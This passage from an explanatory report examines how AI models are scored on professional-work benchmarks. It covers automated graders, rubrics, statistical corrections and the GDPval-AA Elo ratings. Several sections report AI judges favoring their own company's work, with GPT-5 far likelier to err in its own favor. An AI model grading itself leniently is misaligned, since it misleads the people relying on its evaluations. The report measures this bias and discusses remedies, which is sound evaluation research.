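The difficulty estimates also become outdated. If earlier models failed every task in a group, the method treats those tasks as equally hard. A stronger model will quickly reach that group, and evaluators will have no basis for choosing among its tasks until experts have graded more work from models that can do some of them.

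## Replacing expert graders with AI graders

Experts take almost two hours to grade one GDPval deliverable. An AI model is faster and cheaper, so evaluators could grade many more tasks if they could trust its grades. OpenAI built an automated grader for GDPval but still recommends using human experts.

### How close GDPval's automated grader comes to experts

The grader is a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained to compare deliverables the way its experts do. To test it, Patwardhan and colleagues had it judge work that experts had already graded. They turned every verdict into a number: 1 if the grader preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. If *H* is the expert's number and *A* is the automated grader's, then

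agreement = 1 − |*H* − *A*|

GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, averaged over all the graded work. By the same measure, experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

Those figures should be compared with a baseline, because a grader can reach fairly high agreement without reading the deliverables. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. One that always chose the human's deliverable would have agreed with experts about 63% of the time on GPT-5's work and at least 87% of the time on GPT-4o's, because both models usually lost. This helps explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models.

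The 5-point gap in agreement also corresponds to a larger gap in accuracy. In the earlier simple error model, experts who agree with each other 70.8% of the time each pick the worse deliverable in about 18% of comparisons. An automated grader that agrees with them 65.7% of the time would pick the worse one in about 26%, which is almost 50% more mistakes. Even a perfect grader would agree with individual experts only 82% of the time.

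OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable and left them out of the agreement figures. The grader has no internet access, so it can't judge tasks that require finding music online, for example. It can run only Python, which ruled out three software tasks, and it struggles with sounds other than speech. It also lacks some fonts, so a few human deliverables render differently than they would on the expert's own computer.

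Some researchers have graded GDPval with other models. *BRIDGE* (2026), a study that predicts how long tasks take people, used Gemini 3 Pro to rate each deliverable from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 or 5 as a success. Gemini had no human deliverable to compare against, and *BRIDGE* calls the ratings at best a proxy for the experts' preferences.

### Why high agreement can still produce the wrong ranking

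An automated grader can rank models correctly even if it misgrades some deliverables. If it added 5 points to every model's score, the ranking would stay the same. The ranking goes wrong when the grader's mistakes help some models more than others, and its rate of agreement with experts doesn't show which models those mistakes favor.

An automated grader can be equally accurate for two models and still reverse their ranking. Suppose experts would give model A a score of 85% and model B a score of 83%, and the grader agrees with them on 90% of each model's tasks. If it wrongly fails 7% of A's tasks and wrongly passes 3%, A scores 81%. If it wrongly passes 7% of B's tasks and wrongly fails 3%, B scores 87%. B then leads by 6 points instead of trailing by 2.

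*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) calculates how far an AI grader's errors can distort model scores. If a grader agrees with the experts on a share *r* of each model's tasks, its score for a model can be off by up to 1 − *r* in either direction, so two models' scores must differ by more than 2(1 − *r*) before their order is certain. At 90% agreement, that is 20 points. Ranking models 2 points apart with certainty would require more than 99% agreement.

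This is the worst case, and a real grader's mistakes may be similar enough across models to preserve most of the ranking. But Dorner and colleagues also found serious errors in practice. Llama-3 70B answers 79% of MMLU correctly, and when they used its answers as the answer key, the ranking of the ten best models changed considerably.

A weak grader can even penalize improvement. Suppose several models take a quiz with two options per question, and each gets right everything the grader gets right, plus some questions the grader gets wrong. The grader marks those extra correct answers as wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score and the whole ranking is reversed. Something similar could happen on GDPval if a model avoided a subtle tax error that both the human expert and the automated grader had missed.

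### Graders that favor their own work

GDPval's automated grader agreed less with experts on work from OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to self-preference, a grader's tendency to favor its own work or that of related models. Close contests are also harder to judge, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because the grader came closest to the experts' own level of agreement on other companies' models, including Claude Opus 4.1, the top scorer. Agreement rates don't show which side the grader favored when it disagreed with the experts, so we can't use them to calculate how many points, if any, it added to GPT-5's score.

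Measuring self-preference directly requires tasks where the correct grade is known. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used two tasks that a program can check: following simple instructions such as "no commas", and writing code that has to pass tests. The researchers looked only at requirements a model had failed, and counted how often an AI judge wrongly marked them as met. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own work by its error rate on work from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, even if the judge is lenient with all models.

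On the coding test, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20. It was also the most accurate of the 12 judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it was far more likely to make mistakes in its own favor. Most other judges had ratios between 0.8 and 2.3 on this test, and on the instruction test only two judges had a statistically significant bias. Self-preference therefore has to be measured separately for each grader and kind of task.

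Self-preference can also be large enough to change a leaderboard. On HealthBench, where judges check medical conversations against human-written criteria, Pombal and colleagues found that it shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did. Only 4.6 points separated the first and fifth models on GDPval in April 2026. Because HealthBench has no certain ground truth, the researchers used the panel's majority verdict as the reference. That probably understates the bias, since the panel's members may share it.

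Self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparisons than when judges checked criteria one at a time, perhaps because a model recognizes its own work more easily next to someone else's. The researchers left GPT-5 and Claude out of that experiment to save money, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for the strongest graders. Unlike the experiment, GDPval has graders compare AI work with a person's, which might make the AI's work even easier to recognize.

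### Panels of graders

One remedy is to use graders from several companies. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists three graders for GDPval-AA, the company's version of the test: GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic. The system picks one at random for each comparison, except that tasks with audio or video always go to Gemini, which can process those files directly. The grader sees two anonymous deliverables in random order.

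This reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. Suppose each grader's favoritism adds 9 points to the win rate of its own company's models. Each grader handles about a third of the comparisons, so those models gain about 3 points. If the three companies' models gain equally, the ranking among them won't change much, but they will all still have an unfair advantage over models from companies without a grader on the panel.

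Picking one grader per comparison also means a majority vote can't correct that grader's mistakes. In its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, Artificial Analysis has all three graders check every criterion and averages their verdicts. It tested that panel for self-preference and found little. Using all three graders costs about three times as much as using one, but still far less than hiring lawyers.

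Pombal and colleagues tested majority voting with five judges from different model families. The panel was at least as accurate as its individual members and less biased toward the members' own work, though some of this bias remained. The quality of the judges mattered more than their diversity, so adding a weak judge just to represent another company may not help. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, replaced its panel with a single judge in a later version, which made grading faster and more transparent.

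The AI judges on a panel can also agree with each other without agreeing with experts. In *FinProBench* (2026), a test of financial deliverables, AI judges from four companies gave the same verdict on a criterion 89.5% of the time. This shows that the judges read the criteria consistently, but not that a financial professional would read them the same way. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and AI models grade legal answers, describes a Thai bar exam study in which the rules allowed two readings. Of 26 AI judges, 22 scored in or near the majority reading of three human examiners. None reproduced the minority reading, although it was also defensible. If experts disagree because they have different tastes, replacing them with such a panel would make the scores look more certain than they should.

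An automated grader may still match the experts' consensus better than a single expert does. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 compared pairs of research reports and agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. But the test had just ten pairs, and the 95% interval for the 68% figure is 54% to 80%.

### Writing the criteria once

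Experts still decide what good work contains, but they write it down only once, in a rubric. An automated grader then checks every model's deliverable against that rubric.

The savings grow with the number of models. *SoK* reports that each item in PLawBench, a Chinese legal benchmark, took experts about three hours to build, including the rubric. At that pace, writing rubrics for GDPval's 220 public tasks would take 660 hours and cost about $31,000 at the hourly rate behind GDPval's grading costs. Having experts grade each task once costs about $19,000 per model, so the rubrics would cost less than expert grading once two models are tested. More detailed rubrics would take longer. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, averages 150 criteria per task, and several bankers had to agree on each rubric.

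A rubric also makes grading easier, because it is simpler to check whether a spreadsheet uses the correct tax rate than to decide which of two spreadsheets a client would prefer. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of tasks from banking, consulting and law, uses rubrics. One model finds the file or message that a criterion refers to, and a judge, Gemini 3 Flash, decides whether the work meets the criterion. The judge sees the finished work but not the steps the model being tested took to produce it.

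To check the judge, the team collected 747 labels on 249 criteria from experts who had not seen the judge's grades. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, is also ranked on the leaderboard, so it might favor its own work. Of the 84 criteria in this check that concerned its own work, it wrongly passed one, or about 1%, although with so few criteria the true rate could be as high as 6%. The judge also graded every criterion correctly on the benchmark's 480 reference solutions, but a judge that passed everything would have done just as well if those solutions met all their criteria, as they should.

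A cheap model can be a good enough judge. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compared ten candidate judges with the majority verdicts of human graders and chose DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which isn't on its leaderboard. On a scale where 1 means no wrong passes and no wrong fails, it scored 0.970, the same as Claude Opus 4.8. Agreement with human graders depends heavily on the criteria, though. On *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which tests long research reports, judges scored between 0.72 and 0.76 on a similar scale. When they could also give partial credit, their scores fell by about 0.2.

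Small error rates add up when a deliverable must meet every criterion to pass. GDP.pdf has about 13 criteria per task. If a grader wrongly failed 3% of criteria, independently of one another, a flawless answer would pass only about 67% of the time. That ceiling is lower than the one expert disagreement creates on GDPval.

### What a rubric misses

A rubric can contain only what its author thought of. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for legal work. They used different prompts to have Claude Opus 4.6 complete 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Practicing attorneys then graded the results by rubric, using criteria that other legal experts had written, and by pairwise comparison.

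| | Rubric scores | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgments | 1,539 | 1,530 |
| Correlation with the intended order | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| How often the better work won | 54% | 67% |

The correlations run from −1 to 1, and guessing would give a win rate of 50%. The rubric scores hardly reflected the differences in quality, while the pairwise comparisons recovered the intended order almost perfectly and took less than half as long. But individual attorneys often preferred the supposedly worse work, so the order became clear only after the researchers combined about 17 verdicts on each pair.

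GPT-5.4 also did better with pairwise comparisons than with the rubric, but *SoK* reports correlations of only 0.38 and 0.20. Switching to pairwise comparisons therefore let it detect only some of the differences the attorneys saw.

The experiment may underestimate rubrics. *SoK* points out that the prompts changed every aspect of quality together, while real answers differ in which issues they cover, which rubrics are designed to detect. Nobody had also checked beforehand whether these rubrics could separate good answers from bad ones. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) found the opposite result with feedback on student essays. GPT-5.5 matched the experts' preference in 92% of 136 pairs when it used yes-or-no criteria tailored to the essay, and in 79% when it compared the two pieces of feedback directly. A rubric may work well if its criteria are specific enough, but only a comparison with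 expert judgments can show whether they are.

Grading with a rubric can also give a high score to work with a fatal flaw. In a Polish study that *SoK* describes, AI models wrote three judgments for an exam that qualifies people to hear procurement appeals. The exam committee failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them between 8 and 37 points out of 100. An automated grader with the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them between 85 and 90. The grader apparently gave points for the many things the judgments got right and didn't treat the errors as disqualifying.

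### Correcting many cheap grades with a few expert ones

Experts can grade a small share of the work to measure how far off the AI grader is. *Xpertbench* (2026), a test of expert-level tasks, gives its AI grader a few expert assessments as examples. This may make the grader more accurate, but it doesn't measure the remaining bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluations treat the AI grader's verdicts as correct or make only rough corrections to them.

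Statisticians have a more rigorous method called prediction-powered inference. Experts and the automated grader both grade the same *n* tasks, and the automated grader alone grades *N* more. The evaluator takes the automated score on the *N* tasks and adds the average difference between the expert and automated grades on the *n* shared tasks:

estimate = (mean of *A* on *N* tasks) + (mean of *H* − *A* on *n* tasks)

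*H* and *A* are again the expert's and the automated grader's verdicts, now with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The second term removes the grader's bias on average, provided that the shared tasks are a random selection. The variance of the estimate is

variance = Var(*A*) / *N* + Var(*H* − *A*) / *n*

More automated grades shrink only the first part. The second depends on how often the two graders disagree, and only more expert grades can shrink it.

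Suppose experts grade 200 of a model's deliverables, and the automated grader grades those and 1,000 others. On the 200 shared tasks, the verdicts are:

| | Expert passes | Expert fails |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grader passes | 152 | 20 |
| Automated grader fails | 8 | 20 |

The experts pass 80% and the automated grader passes 86%, so its pass rate is 6 points too high. If the grader passes 87% of the other 1,000, the corrected estimate is 87 − 6 = 81%.

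The two graders agree on 86% of the tasks, but the correction barely helps. The standard error of the experts' 200 grades alone is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 points. It is still 2.8 points with the extra 1,000 automated grades, because estimating the automated grader's bias from 200 tasks is almost as hard as estimating the score itself.

We can do better by averaging the corrected estimate with the experts' plain average. The best weight for the corrected estimate is

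λ = Cov(*H*, *A*) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) × Var(*A*)]

Here λ is about 0.5, which gives a final estimate of 80.5%. The variance becomes

variance = [Var(*H*) / *n*] × [1 − ρ² / (1 + *n*/*N*)]

where ρ is the correlation between the expert and automated verdicts. In the example ρ² is 0.27, so the standard error falls to 2.5 points. That is as precise as about 258 expert grades. The 1,000 automated grades therefore do the work of 58 expert ones, which would cost about $5,000 at GDPval's rate.

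### Why the saving is limited

With unlimited automated grades, the formula simplifies. The evaluator then needs 1 − ρ² times as many expert grades as before, or 73% in the example. Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method can do better with the same kind of data. They then proved that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 under certain conditions, so automated grades can save at most half of the expert grades. The conditions are:

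- Every verdict, from an expert or the automated grader, is a pass or a fail.
- The tasks are independent random draws from the same source, and so are the ones that experts grade.
- The automated grader agrees with the experts on at least half of the tasks, but on no larger a share than the model passes.

The paper uses the last condition to express the idea that the grader is no better than the model. The condition means exactly this in a quiz with two options per question, because agreement there equals the grader's own accuracy. In other settings, the comparison is fair only if judging the work is about as hard as doing it.

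To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model fails 10% of its tasks and a grader agrees with the experts on 90%, so the grader's mistakes are as common as the model's failures. If the grader catches every real failure but also wrongly fails another 10% of the tasks, the experts would fail only half of the deliverables it fails. ρ² is then 0.44, so automated grading could reduce the number of expert grades needed by at most 44%.

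Actual savings are often smaller. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving for several models on MMLU and on MT-Bench, where experts had compared the responses. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the saving stayed below half, except when the strongest models judged a much weaker one on MMLU. Letting the grader express uncertainty increased the saving slightly, but it still didn't exceed half when the model being graded was at least as good as the grader.

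### Whether the limit applies to GDPval

GDPval's verdicts meet the pass-or-fail condition if ties count as passes, as they do in the win-or-tie rate. If experts graded a random sample of GDPval's tasks, the correction would estimate the model's score on the full set. It wouldn't estimate the score on all professional work, because OpenAI didn't choose the tasks at random from that work. Experts would still have to grade any tasks that the automated grader can't handle.

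The condition on agreement doesn't hold for every model. The models in the first round each passed less than half of their comparisons, while the automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them. GPT-5.5 passed 84.9%, so the theorem covers it unless the automated grader agrees with experts on more than 84.9% of GPT-5.5's work. Agreement that high seems unlikely, since experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time on the earlier models, but OpenAI hasn't published the figure.

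The savings would be small even where the theorem doesn't apply. We can estimate the savings from the agreement rate for a model that wins half its comparisons, like Claude Opus 4.1 in the first round. If there are no ties and the grader's mistakes favor each side equally, ρ is twice the agreement rate, minus 1.

| Automated grader | Agreement with one expert | Expert grades saved, at most |
|---|---|---|
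| GDPval's current grader | 66% | 10% |
| As good as a second expert | 71% | 17% |
| Always picks the better deliverable | 82% | 42% |

If all of the current grader's mistakes favored the same side, the 10% could rise to about 19%. Under the simple error model in the last row, even a perfect grader would save fewer than half of the expert grades, because part of each expert's verdict is chance or personal taste, which no automated grader can predict.

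These figures also assume an unlimited supply of extra tasks, but the public set has only 220. If experts grade all of them, as they did in the first round, automated grades on the same tasks add nothing. If experts grade half and the automated grader covers the rest, the 10% saving shrinks to about 5%.

Rubrics can get around the limit because they make judging the work much easier than doing it. Dorner and colleagues show that if the grader makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the maximum reduction in expert grades rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 2/ε. If a model fails 20% of criteria and the grader misjudges 2% of them, the number of expert grades needed could in principle fall by a factor of 20. But those grades would only show whether the work meets each criterion. If the rubric leaves out what makes a report persuasive, correcting the automated grades won't fix the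 omission, and experts would have to judge whole deliverables again to find out how much the rubric missed.

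## Rating models against each other instead of against a human

Patwardhan and colleagues claim that GDPval has no upper limit, but this depends on replacing the human deliverables as the baseline with work from stronger and stronger models. None of OpenAI's launch announcements reports a score against a model baseline, but other evaluators have tried this.

Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of chat responses, compares every model with one fixed opponent, a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. The best of the 72 models on Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page averages 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. As with a fixed human baseline, evaluators have to replace a fixed model baseline once most models beat it, and scores against the new baseline aren't comparable with the old ones.

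A rating system avoids these fresh starts by comparing each model with many others and calculating one score per model from all the results.

### How the ratings work

The best-known ratings are Elo ratings, which come from chess. They predict how often one model beats another from the gap *D* between their ratings:

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

| Rating gap | Predicted share of wins for the higher-rated model |
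|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% |
| 10 points | 51% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 266 points | 82% |
| 400 points | 91% |

The ratings come from the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same logistic curve as item response theory, with an opponent in place of a question. Ties count as half a win for each side. One unit of ability equals about 174 Elo points.

The ratings are the set of numbers that makes the observed results most likely. Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and B beats model C in 60 of 100. Each gap is then about 70 points, so A should beat C about 69% of the time, even if graders never compare the two directly. This assumes that one number can describe how good a model is. If C is unusually good at the tasks A does badly on, the prediction will be wrong.

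The rating scale has no maximum, so a new model that beats the current leader 64% of the time gets a rating 100 points higher, however high the leader's rating is. Rating models against each other also keeps comparisons informative, because the best models can always face opponents they beat only about half the time.

### GDPval-AA

Artificial Analysis applies this method to the 220 public GDPval tasks in a test called GDPval-AA. Every model does each task once, in the same harness, which lets it search the web, run code and look at images. In its first round, OpenAI ran some models in their makers' own apps, so GDPval-AA makes it easier to compare the models themselves. A model has up to 250 turns per task, each made up of one message and its accompanying actions, and can give up on a task it judges impossible.

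An AI judge from a panel of three then receives the request, the reference files and two models' deliverables, and picks the better deliverable. The judge receives documents as text and as images, so it can detect a broken layout. At first, the system spreads each model's comparisons evenly over tasks, judges and opponents. Once it has rough ratings, it mostly pairs models whose ratings are similar.

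For several months the ratings worked as Patwardhan and colleagues had hoped. In January 2026, VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.2 led with 1,442 points. By June, GPT-5.5 had 1,769 points, according to an archived copy of Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*. If the scale stayed the same in between, GPT-5.5 would beat GPT-5.2 about 87% of the time. On OpenAI's own GDPval, the two models were 14 percentage points apart, and GPT-5.5 was already at 85%, which left little room for higher scores.

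### Three versions of the scale

The formula uses only the gaps between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change its predictions. Artificial Analysis sets the scale by giving one competitor, the anchor, a fixed rating. It has changed the anchor twice, along with other parts of the test.

| Version | Judges | Turn limit | What fixes the scale | A leading rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
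| First (January 2026) | One Gemini model | 100 | An earlier reference point | 1,442 (GPT-5.2, January) |
| v2 (June 2026) | Panel of three | 250 | Human performance at 1,000 | 1,818 (Claude Fable 5, June) |
| v2.1 (September 2026) | Panel of three | 250 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 | 1,866 (Claude Opus 5.5, November) |

The switch to v2 moved ratings by different amounts, though a new anchor should move them all equally. Claude Opus 4.8 fell 252 points, from 1,890 to 1,638. Claude Fable 5 fell 114 points, from 1,932 on June 11 (Doroshenko, 2026, in *AI Benchmark Digest*) to 1,818 when Artificial Analysis (2026) announced v2 days later. Its lead over Opus 4.8 grew from 42 points to 180, which raises its predicted share of wins from 56% to 74%.

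The new judges may have seen more difference between the two models, or Fable 5 may have made better use of the extra turns. Artificial Analysis changed the judges, the turn limit, the software and the anchor together, so we can't separate these causes using the published ratings. The ratings do show that the size of a lead depends on the test's setup as well as on the models.

Version 2 also seemed to offer a comparison with people, because it set human performance at 1,000. GPT-5.5 started at 1,531, so it should have beaten human work about 96% of the time. But OpenAI's expert graders judged GPT-5.5 at least as good as the human in only 84.9% of comparisons. Even if all of those had been wins, the gap would be about 300 points, not 531. The AI judges may have rated AI work higher than the experts did, or GPT-5.5 may have done better in Artificial Analysis' harness. Artificial Analysis didn't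 explain in its announcement how it measured human performance, so it is hard to know which figure to trust. Version 2.1 anchors the scale to a model instead, so 1,000 is no longer defined as human performance.

While GDPval-AA was part of Artificial Analysis' overall index of model ability, the company froze each model's rating when it added the model. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, it then converted the frozen v2 rating to a score between 0 and 1:

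score = (rating − 500) / 2,000

Freezing kept a model's index score from changing whenever another model was added. The formula brought back an upper limit by counting any rating above 2,500 as 1, but no model was close to that.

### The leaders in November 2026

By late November 2026, the top of the leaderboard was crowded. The table shows the first eight entries on Artificial Analysis's list, with their 95% confidence intervals. "Max" and "xhigh" set how much a model reasons before it answers, and max is the higher setting.

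| Rank | Model | Developer | Rating | Leader's predicted share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Anthropic | 1,866 ± 26 | – |
| 2 | Muse Wonder Full (max) | Meta | 1,857 ± 25 | 51% |
| 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi | 1,856 ± 27 | 51% |
| 4 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | Anthropic | 1,838 ± 23 | 54% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh) | Anthropic | 1,836 ± 22 | 54% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Anthropic | 1,830 ± 27 | 55% |
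| 7 | Qwen4 Max | Alibaba | 1,809 ± 24 | 58% |
| 8 | Muse Wonder (max) | Meta | 1,770 ± 23 | 63% |

If the errors in the ratings are independent, the gap between first and sixth place is 36 points, plus or minus 37, so chance could explain the order of the first six. The leader is clearly ahead of seventh place, by 57 points, plus or minus 35.

The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues leads to a similar result. If we replace the standard errors in their formula with these, the normalized range between the first and fifth models is 1.7, below the 1.96 needed to count them as different. The range for OpenAI's five leading GDPval scores from April was 1.27 at full test size, so GDPval-AA separates its leading models only slightly better.

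Detecting a 10-point lead with 80% power takes about 9,500 independent head-to-head comparisons. AI judges could make that many comparisons cheaply, but with only 220 tasks they would have to judge each pair of deliverables about 43 times. Like repeated expert grades, the extra verdicts wouldn't measure how the models would do on other tasks or on a second attempt.

The published intervals may leave out this kind of uncertainty. Artificial Analysis also uses pairwise comparisons to score Code2Video-AA, a test of AI-designed videos, and notes that the intervals for that test don't cover variation between tasks or between repeated runs. If the same is true of GDPval-AA, its leading models are even harder to separate than they appear in the table.

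### Why the leaders are so close

The unlimited scale didn't prevent this crowding, because a better model gets a higher rating only if the tasks allow it to do better work and the judges notice that the work is better.

The leaders may really be equally good. The top three come from different companies, so their ratings aren't similar just because one company tested several versions of the same model, which was a concern with OpenAI's top five. They could still be good at different things. If one model wins most of the spreadsheet tasks and another wins most of the slide deck tasks, they can have equal ratings even though a customer would notice the difference.

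The judges may also miss differences that an expert would notice. If an AI judge misses the one wrong assumption in a financial model that otherwise looks fine, its choice between that model and a correct one is close to random. Or the tasks may no longer leave room for improvement. If two price quotes are both correct, for example, the judge can only choose by appearance or call a tie.

Some evidence suggests that models can still improve on these tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, is rated 136 points higher than Claude Opus 5, released in July, a gap that predicts it would win 69% of comparisons between them. Extra reasoning also raised ratings near the top of the list. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 96 points by going from xhigh to max, and Claude Fable 5.2 gained 77. Chance would not easily explain either gain. On OpenAI's expert-graded version, by contrast, the slower Pro versions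 of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored no higher than the standard ones. The AI judges preferred the work that took more reasoning, but it isn't known whether experts would agree.

Opus 5.5 gained only 30 points from the same change, but this is weak evidence that it was close to the limit, because Claude Fable 5.1 gained just 26 points from a much lower starting point. None of the October and November models has clearly beaten Opus 5.5, but two months is too short to tell whether progress on these tasks has stopped.

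Artificial Analysis could narrow down the causes by having several AI judges compare the same pairs of deliverables from the leading models. If the judges agreed on most tasks but each model won about half of them, the models would have different strengths that cancel out. If the judges often disagreed, experts could compare the same pairs. If the experts agreed with each other, the AI judges would be the problem. If the experts disagreed too, the deliverables might be equally good, or the choice might be a matter of taste. A harder set of tasks could then show whether the models still differ when there is more room to do well.

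### Correcting for judges who make mistakes

Unreliable judges also shrink the gaps between ratings. Since v2.1, Artificial Analysis has corrected for this with Crowd-BT, an extension of the Bradley-Terry model. However, the company still describes the final score as a plain Bradley-Terry rating in one line of its methodology. It also uses Crowd-BT for AA-Briefcase, its test of longer office projects.

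Crowd-BT gives a judge a quality η, the probability that it reports its comparison the right way round. If a perfectly reliable judge would prefer model A with probability *p*, the real judge prefers it with probability

*q* = η*p* + (1 − η)(1 − *p*)

This is the same relationship as in the earlier model of expert errors, with η in place of 1 − *e*. If η is 0.9 and a perfect judge would prefer A's work 82% of the time, the real judge would prefer it about 76% of the time. A plain Bradley-Terry calculation would turn that 76% into a gap of about 198 points, while Crowd-BT recovers the true gap of 266.

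The correction matters most when one model is much better than the other. With η at 0.9, even a model that always produces the better work can win only 90% of its comparisons. Without the correction, it could never appear more than about 380 points ahead of an opponent in direct comparisons. This would create another upper limit, which the rating system is meant to avoid.

Artificial Analysis estimates the judges' accuracy, η, from past GDPval-AA judgments. This is possible without knowing the right answers, because mistakes make the results inconsistent. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, and B beats C 80% of the time. If the judges made no mistakes, A should beat C 94% of the time. If they are right only 90% of the time (η = 0.9), A should beat C only 88% of the time. The size of this shortfall across many models can be used to estimate how often the judges err.

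Crowd-BT measures only how consistent the judges are. If they all rate polished layout above correct figures, they will look reliable and the bias will remain. Crowd-BT also assumes that a judge's mistakes are equally likely to help either side, so it can't correct for a judge that scores its own company's models too favorably.

Crowd-BT also can't do much to separate the leading models. In a close contest with η at 0.9, it makes the gap between two models about 25% wider, but it widens the margin of error by the same proportion, so the evidence for their order is no stronger. Artificial Analysis found that v2.1 changed the ratings but largely preserved the order.

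### What the ratings leave out

A win-or-tie rate against a fixed human baseline means roughly the same thing from year to year if the graders and tasks stay the same. But a rating depends on the other models and on the anchor. Claude Fable 5 started v2 with 1,818 points, and in July OpenAI quoted its v2 rating as 1,760. This drop isn't evidence that the model got worse, because a rating can drift like this as new opponents and comparisons are added.

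Mixing versions can lead to worse mistakes. That July rating of 1,760 is higher than the 1,730 that Claude Opus 5 had in November, but the first is on the v2 scale and the second is on v2.1, so we can't tell from them which model is better.

A company can also raise its ranking by testing many variants of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots' answers and where Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. If a company published only the best result from 27 equally good variants on a test with GDPval-AA's margin of error, that result would be about 27 points too high on average, which is most of the gap between first and fifth place in November.

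The same paper found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had received less than a third between them. Extra data from the arena could raise a model's performance on a related test by up to 112% in relative terms. GDPval-AA's first round of balanced comparisons reduces the risk of unequal exposure, but developers can still practice because the tasks and the judges' names are public.

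The ratings' most important omission is that they don't show whether a model's work is good enough to use. If every model makes the same tax error, no model loses points for it, because the error appears on both sides of each comparison. Like the win-or-tie rate, the ratings also don't show how serious a model's failures are. Suppose one model makes a dangerous mistake in 5% of its deliverables and another does so in 1%. The first model could still win 60% of their comparisons because its other work is better presented, and it would then be rated 70 points higher.

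OpenAI's experts found that about half of the GPT-5 deliverables that lost to the human's were still acceptable. A rating system can't produce a figure like that, however many comparisons it collects, because its judges only decide which deliverable is better. A company deciding whether to hand over its bookkeeping to a model needs someone to check the work against a standard the company cares about.

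## Setting harder tasks and stricter pass marks

If the top models' scores on GDPval are close together because its tasks have become too easy, evaluators can set harder tasks. They can also keep the same tasks and make the pass mark stricter, for example by requiring a model to succeed on every attempt. Both changes lower scores but don't always make models easier to tell apart.

### Four harder tests

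Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects for *Remote Labor Index*, most of them past jobs by freelancers on the site Upwork. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features. The freelancers reported spending a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours per project. An AI's version passes if a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's.

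APEX-Agents has shorter tasks in banking, consulting and law, but hides the relevant files among irrelevant ones. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks from four simulated business projects, which each span several weeks and together contain thousands of files. A model does each task in a separate run without seeing its own earlier work, but for tasks set in later weeks it may receive standard versions of the earlier documents.

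The research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, the newest of the four, in November 2026. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that AI revenue will come mostly from fields that can use the strongest models profitably, so they left out government, real estate and insurance, which GDPval's method of choosing fields by GDP would favor.

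| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | GDPx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Mercor | Artificial Analysis | SemiAnalysis and 14 data companies |
| Source of tasks | Mostly past freelance jobs | Professionals, with AI help to make tasks harder | Industry experts | Specialist data companies |
| Human time | 29 hours on average | 2 hours on average | Projects of several weeks | – |
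| Grading | Majority of three people | AI judge with a rubric | AI judges, with a rubric and pairwise comparisons | Pass or fail in law and finance, varies elsewhere |
| Top score | 4% (February 2026) | 30% (February 2026) | 1,811 Elo points (December 2026) | 19.3% (November 2026) |

Claude Opus 4.6 held both February records. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, so those scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

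These harder benchmarks may also have understated what models could do at the time. Brand and Burnham found that the first Remote Labor Index tests gave models one hour per project and few useful programs. After the builders extended the time and installed more software, Opus 4.5 still scored 4%, so the old set-up wasn't the main reason for the low scores. But some professional programs, such as Photoshop, still couldn't run on the models' Linux system. APEX-Agents gave models 79 special tools, many of which only repackaged ordinary Python tools that the models probably knew better.

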